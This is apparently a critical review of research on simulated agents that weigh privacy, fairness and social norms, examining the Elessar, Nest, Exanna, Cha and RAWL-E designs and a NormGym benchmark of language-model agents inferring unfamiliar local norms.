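The Times Square example shows the difference. If Frank's and Harold's experiences are measured as in the simulation, by multiplying each utility by its weight and adding up the results for each person, the options look like this:

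| Option | Frank | Harold | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with all | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Share with common friends | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Share with Grace only | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 0.5 |

On these numbers, the paper's own example of fairness goes against maximin. Elessar chooses to tell only Grace, which leaves Frank with 0.5, while both alternatives leave everyone with at least 1.5. A utilitarian would make the same choice as Elessar because it has the highest total.

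(*S* ranks the options differently from the total here because VIKOR rescales every criterion to the same range before applying the weights. This shrinks the difference that the options make to Harold's privacy.)

Many people would still side with Harold, but probably because he asked Frank not to publicise where he was, not because he would otherwise be worse off than Frank. Maximin doesn't capture this reason to respect his prohibition.

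*R* may be closer to maximin in the simulation than in Times Square. The paper shows utilities for only one respondent, who never has more than two non-zero values in any situation and often has only one. When one value accounts for most of a person's experience, protecting that value also protects their experience overall. This could explain why Elessar raised the worst experience, which the researchers did measure for each person as a whole.

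Elessar is better described as a compromise between total welfare and protection against large losses. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022), a survey of ethical principles in computer science, lists it under both utilitarianism and maximin. RAWL-E, a later design from Ajmeri's group, does take the minimum over whole agents (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2024, *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*).

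The design of the comparison also favoured Elessar. Its agents know everyone's preferences exactly and look for options that avoid large losses, and the researchers then score the outcomes using those same preferences. Of the three other strategies, only the most-restrictive one is designed to avoid losses, and only losses of privacy. It is therefore unsurprising that Elessar did better on the worst experience.

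The simulation would have been more informative if it had also compared Elessar with an agent that maximises total utility and one that applies maximin to whole people. Ajmeri and colleagues say that majority choice corresponds to utility maximisation, but it counts only how many people prefer each option and ignores how strongly they feel. An agent that maximised total utility in every interaction would have had at least as high a mean as Elessar. Without these two comparisons, we can't tell from the simulation how much average benefit Elessar gives up or how close it comes to the best possible worst case.

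The researchers report p-values below 0.01 for Elessar's lead on the mean, the worst experience and fairness in the mixed society, which makes the differences look more impressive than they are. White, Rassweiler and colleagues argue in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* that such p-values mean little, because a researcher can make them as small as desired by running the simulation more times. They recommend looking at the size of the difference instead.

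Ajmeri and colleagues call their effect sizes large because they exceed 0.8 standard deviations. However, Elessar leads majority choice on the mean by only 0.029, which can exceed 0.8 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is below 0.04. In a typical interaction, the best-off and worst-off people are more than 3.6 points apart, so the standard deviation must describe how much averages over many people vary. An individual user would be unlikely to notice this "large" effect. Elessar's lead of 0.57 on the worst experience is more substantial.

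In the abstract, the researchers also state that their results are stable across societies of different sizes and connectedness. The paper reports only one size (580 agents) and one network. Ajmeri repeats the statement in his dissertation but reports only the same network. His defence slides show varied networks only for Poros.

The researchers may have run other sizes without publishing the results. They describe a network with 3,445 links in which each agent has about 10. Those figures would fit a society of about 690 agents, while 580 agents with 10 links each would have only 2,900 links.

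## Simulations of how norms emerge among learning agents

Elessar agents know everyone's preferences from the start and don't learn, but in other simulations Singh, Ajmeri and their students study agents that learn how to behave from the consequences of their actions. The researchers say a norm has emerged when more than 90% of agents act the same way in the same circumstances. Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive numerical rewards and come to prefer the actions that brought higher rewards. Some of the findings follow from the rewards the researchers chose.

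### Punishments, warnings and hints

People glare at queue-jumpers but rarely fine them. In *Noe*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021) simulated 400 agents queuing for food, which reacted to queue-jumping with numbers representing anger and guilt. These agents kept to the queue 99% of the time, compared with 88% for agents that used plain sanctions. They also waited longer (8.95 steps compared with 2.55), probably because three times as many of the plain-sanction agents died, which shortened their queue.

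Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, developed this idea into Nest, which distinguishes three reactions to a violation. Suppose Becka goes to a café with symptoms of COVID-19:

- **Sanction.** Alice reports Becka, who has to go into quarantine.
- **Tell.** Charlie warns Becka that going out with symptoms will get her quarantined.
- **Hint.** David turns cold towards Becka, who has to infer why.

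A sanction reduces an agent's reward by 1 point. Agents treat a tell or a hint as a forecast of a sanction, which adds a term to the reward: *F* = *γκ*Φ(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s*, *a*). Φ is the reward or penalty the agent associates with taking action *a* in state *s*, the primes mark the next state and action, and *γ* discounts the future slightly. *κ* is the probability that the sanction will follow, which is 0.5 after a tell, such as Charlie's warning, and 0.3 after a hint, such as David's coldness. The warning therefore has half the weight of a real quarantine. The researchers chose these values by trial and say that other values give similar trends.

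They tested Nest on 100 agents that moved between their homes, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic for 2,000 steps. At the start, 30 agents were infected, and one norm was already in force, under which healthy agents prohibited visibly ill agents from entering public places. The agents often misjudged one another's health, and a healthy agent looked ill to others a fifth of the time.

The researchers compared five societies over 20 runs. In one, agents did not react to violations. In the other four, agents communicated equally often, but in some of these societies they replaced about half of the sanctions with tells, hints or displays of emotion. An emotional display had an immediate effect but did not indicate what would happen later.

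| Measure | No reactions | Sanctions only | Sanctions and emotions | Sanctions and tells | Nest (sanctions and hints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 46.3% | 77.6% | 67.1% | 76.3% | 97.5% |
| Infected | 13.3% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Dead | 41.0% | 19.8% | 29.1% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| Vaccinated | 82.4% | 36.7% | 32.7% | 35.3% | 93.6% |
| Infected agents staying home | 61% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
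| Goal satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Nest did best on every measure, and a vaccination norm emerged only in Nest. Tzeng and colleagues credit both hints and direct messages with faster norm emergence and better outcomes. But in the table, the society with tells did no better than the one with sanctions alone, and the society with emotions did worse, so these results don't show that softer reactions work better in general.

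In the researchers' reward scheme, a hint has an immediate effect worth half a sanction, as an emotional display does, in addition to its 30% forecast. A tell has only its 50% forecast, so comparing the two societies doesn't isolate the difference between implied and explicit disapproval.

Most agents that never reacted to one another got vaccinated, but only about a third did in three of the societies with sanctions. This may be because the clinic counted as a public place, so agents that looked ill risked punishment for going there. But the same rule applied in Nest, where almost everyone got vaccinated. Tzeng and colleagues say that Nest agents learned that vaccination maximised their payoff, but they don't explain why the others failed to learn this, so it is hard to tell whether Nest's low death rate reflects a general effect of hints or just the particular rewards in this simulation.

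The researchers also had the agents share one set of learned parameters to make training more efficient. Agents that share a policy will tend to act alike in similar situations anyway. The simulation can show which behaviour such a policy settles on, but it is weaker evidence of whether separate agents would converge on a norm.

### Giving reasons without revealing everything

Poros agents excused a violation by revealing their whole situation, and Ajmeri and colleagues did not list the norms the agents learned. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022), Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh returned to the phone ringer with agents that store norms as if-then rules and breed new rules from successful ones. When these agents broke a norm, they cited the rules behind their choice. In a society that weighted everyone equally, cohesion was 89%, compared with 56%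 when agents gave no explanations.

However, the agents that explained themselves developed only one norm, which was to ring for every call, even in libraries and meetings. Their high cohesion came largely from tolerating interruptions. This makes it more likely that the Poros agents' agreement came from the same tolerance, since the two simulations reward agreement in much the same way.

In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, Amika Singh and Munindar Singh (2023) look at what can justify breaking a norm. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to distinguish objective, subjective and practical claims about whether a deviation is suitable.

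Exanna, which Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) present in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, lets an agent choose which of its reasons to give. In their example, Bella isn't wearing a mask at the office and meets Alice, who is. Bella has an objective reason, that there is no risk of infection there, and a subjective one, that she hates masks because they give her eczema. Her agent proceeds as follows:

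1. **It weighs the options.** The payoff of an action is *f* = Σ *vᵢrᵢ*, where *vᵢ* is the weight of a value and *rᵢ* is the action's payoff for that value. Suppose Bella gives health a weight of 0.7 and freedom 0.3. Going without a mask earns 1 for freedom, and wearing one earns −1. With no risk, health doesn't affect the choice, so going without wins by 0.3 to −0.3. If the risk were high, health would add 1 for wearing a mask and −1 for going without, and wearing one would win by 0.4 to −0.4. The place and other people's reactions also affect the reward.
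2. **It learns rules.** The agent keeps rules that predict rewards accurately, recombines them, and replaces a specific rule with a more general one if the general one predicts better. One of Bella's rules might be "if there is no risk, I prefer no mask and I am with a colleague, then go without".
3. **It withholds private facts.** The agent removes any private fact that relates to neither person's values. Bella's dislike of masks relates to freedom, but she and Alice both care mainly about health. The agent therefore mentions the lack of risk and leaves out her preference and her eczema.
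4. **Alice's agent checks the reason.** It updates its own belief about the risk and works out what it would do in Bella's position. If any of its applicable rules favours going without a mask, it accepts the reason. Otherwise it rejects it and may sanction Bella.

The researchers simulated 200 agents for 30,000 steps and repeated this ten times. Half the agents valued only freedom and half only health. The researchers compared Exanna agents with agents that shared all their information and agents that shared their decision rules without removing anything.

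| Measure | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Social experience (from −3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Privacy (from 0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Departure from own goals (from 0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The privacy score is the share of private facts that an agent withholds, so an agent that withholds facts scores higher by definition. The figure of 0.25 also seems to follow from the set-up. The agents appear to have two private facts, their belief about the risk and their preference about masks. Two agents that both value health can withhold the preference, and two that both value freedom can withhold the belief about risk. When two agents' values differ, each fact matters to one of them, so they withhold nothing. If half of all meetings are between agents with the same values, the average share withheld is 0.25.

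This is also a weakness in the design, because people may most want privacy from those who don't share their values. Exanna protects privacy among like-minded people, but if Bella valued freedom and Alice valued health, Bella's agent would reveal both facts. The simulation also has no penalty for losing privacy, which Tzeng and colleagues say future work should add.

Exanna's agents could share less without having their reasons rejected more often overall. The researchers conclude that Exanna also resolves conflicts better, but the difference is only two percentage points. In a follow-up with less extreme values, 63% of Exanna's reasons succeeded, compared with 61% for agents that shared everything, and this difference was not statistically significant.

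Exanna's higher social experience seems to come partly from agents yielding to others. Agents that valued only freedom drew more disapproval at first, then learned to give up some of that freedom by departing from their own goals more often. Their payoff from their own actions fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.94, while the feedback they received improved from about −0.37 to −0.28.

Bella's example shows how Exanna selects reasons, but the agents in the simulation didn't learn to make her choice. In all three societies, the norm that emerged for a safe office and a health-minded colleague was to wear a mask, even for agents that preferred not to. The payoffs help explain this. Wearing a mask in an office has a payoff of 0.25 and going without has a payoff of −0.25, whatever the risk, so an agent that cares only about health has no reason to go without.

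### When the norm itself is unfair

A norm that emerges among agents can still treat some of them badly. At a simulated crossroads, for example, vehicles on the quieter road learn to stop for those on the busier one and may wait a long time. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) presents Cha, a design that gives agents a form of guilt based on aversion to inequity. Going first becomes less appealing to an agent when the other vehicle has already waited much longer. This reduced the number of vehicles with the longest delay from 650 to 425.

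Fleur represents concern for others as a stable preference. It uses social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people divide resources between themselves and others, as Tzeng explains in *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence* (2023). In simulations of mask wearing, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh found that including this preference improved social experience and made norm emergence more robust.

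Woodgate and colleagues developed RAWL-E without Singh. They argue that agents that learn norms from existing behaviour may copy unfair ones, since what people do isn't always what they ought to do. Self-interested agents may also settle on norms that exploit some for the benefit of others. RAWL-E therefore builds maximin into learning by giving an agent 0.4 points of reward when it improves the position of the worst-off agent and deducting 0.4 when it passes up a chance to do so.

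The researchers tested this on groups of four agents that gathered berries in 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps each. In one scenario, each agent had an allotment, some allotments grew more berries than others, and agents could throw berries to one another. The worst-off agent's well-being, meaning how long it could survive on its health and the berries it carried, averaged 10.8 with RAWL-E, against 7.2 for ordinary learning agents. The Gini index, a measure of inequality, fell from 0.20 to 0.10.

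These gains mainly show that the agents learned what the researchers rewarded, because raising the minimum was both part of the reward and one of the outcomes measured. The increase in total well-being, from 51.5 to 59.8, is more informative, since helping the worst-off could have lowered the total. But the agents didn't eat significantly more berries, so they may just have carried more of them. The baseline agents also earned a reward for throwing berries to others, so RAWL-E outperformed agents that already had some reason to cooperate.

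### What language-model agents have to work out for themselves

All these simulated agents receive information that an agent on a real phone would have to infer, perhaps wrongly. In a real office, for example, David's coldness might have nothing to do with Becka's cough. Nest agents understand every hint, and none of them bluff. Noe agents read emotions correctly, Exanna agents can tell what others value, Cha agents know how much delay others have suffered, and RAWL-E agents can see everyone's well-being.

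Language models could fill some of these gaps because they already contain a lot of information about how people behave. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, found that norms always emerged in their societies of language-model agents, and that conflicts almost disappeared as they did. One of these norms was tipping after meals, which the models' training data would have included. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether such agents can learn a norm that is absent from their training data.

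Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested this with 50 deliberately arbitrary norms. A newcomer controlled by a language model joins five to nine scripted agents in a simple grid version of a place such as a café or a library. It has its own task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, but doesn't know the local norm. The norms fall into four families:

- **Access** norms govern where agents may go, such as leaving only by the left door.
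- **Procedure** norms govern how or when they move, such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination** norms govern how they queue, for instance in a zigzag.
- **Allocation** norms govern who gets what, such as which door each social group may use.

Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X that every agent can see. The newcomer watches and acts for 200 steps, updating a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. Li and colleagues then test the newcomer in new episodes, where it uses its final statement. It succeeds only if it completes the task without violating the norm. The table shows success rates in the layout where the newcomer learned the norm.

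| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol usually follows a norm once it knows it, so the main difficulty is working out the norm. Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in unfamiliar layouts (51.3%), so what it learned wasn't tied to one room. Four small open models succeeded less than 4% of the time. Newer models may do better than these.

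Li and colleagues also report 88% for humans, but this counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms. Fifty people tried two norms each, or about four people per norm, so an average person's score would probably be lower. People can solve most of the tasks, but the 88% doesn't measure how far the models fall short of a typical person.

The models' statements of the norm improved most after they were sanctioned themselves, less after they saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw others break this supposed rule 173 times without a sanction, but changed its mind only after it was sanctioned itself. Nest relies partly on agents learning from reactions directed at others, which the models found hard.

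Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to choose permitted actions and judge whether other agents broke the norm. Its success rate on norms it had not trained on rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

NormGym is easier than Alice's meeting in that a red X is immediate and unmistakable, while a coworker's scowl may come late or be misread. But NormGym is also harder, because a language model's training already covers the expectation that phones should usually be silent in meetings. The results matter most for local expectations that a model can't infer from its training, such as those of a team that welcomes calls from clients but resents every other interruption.
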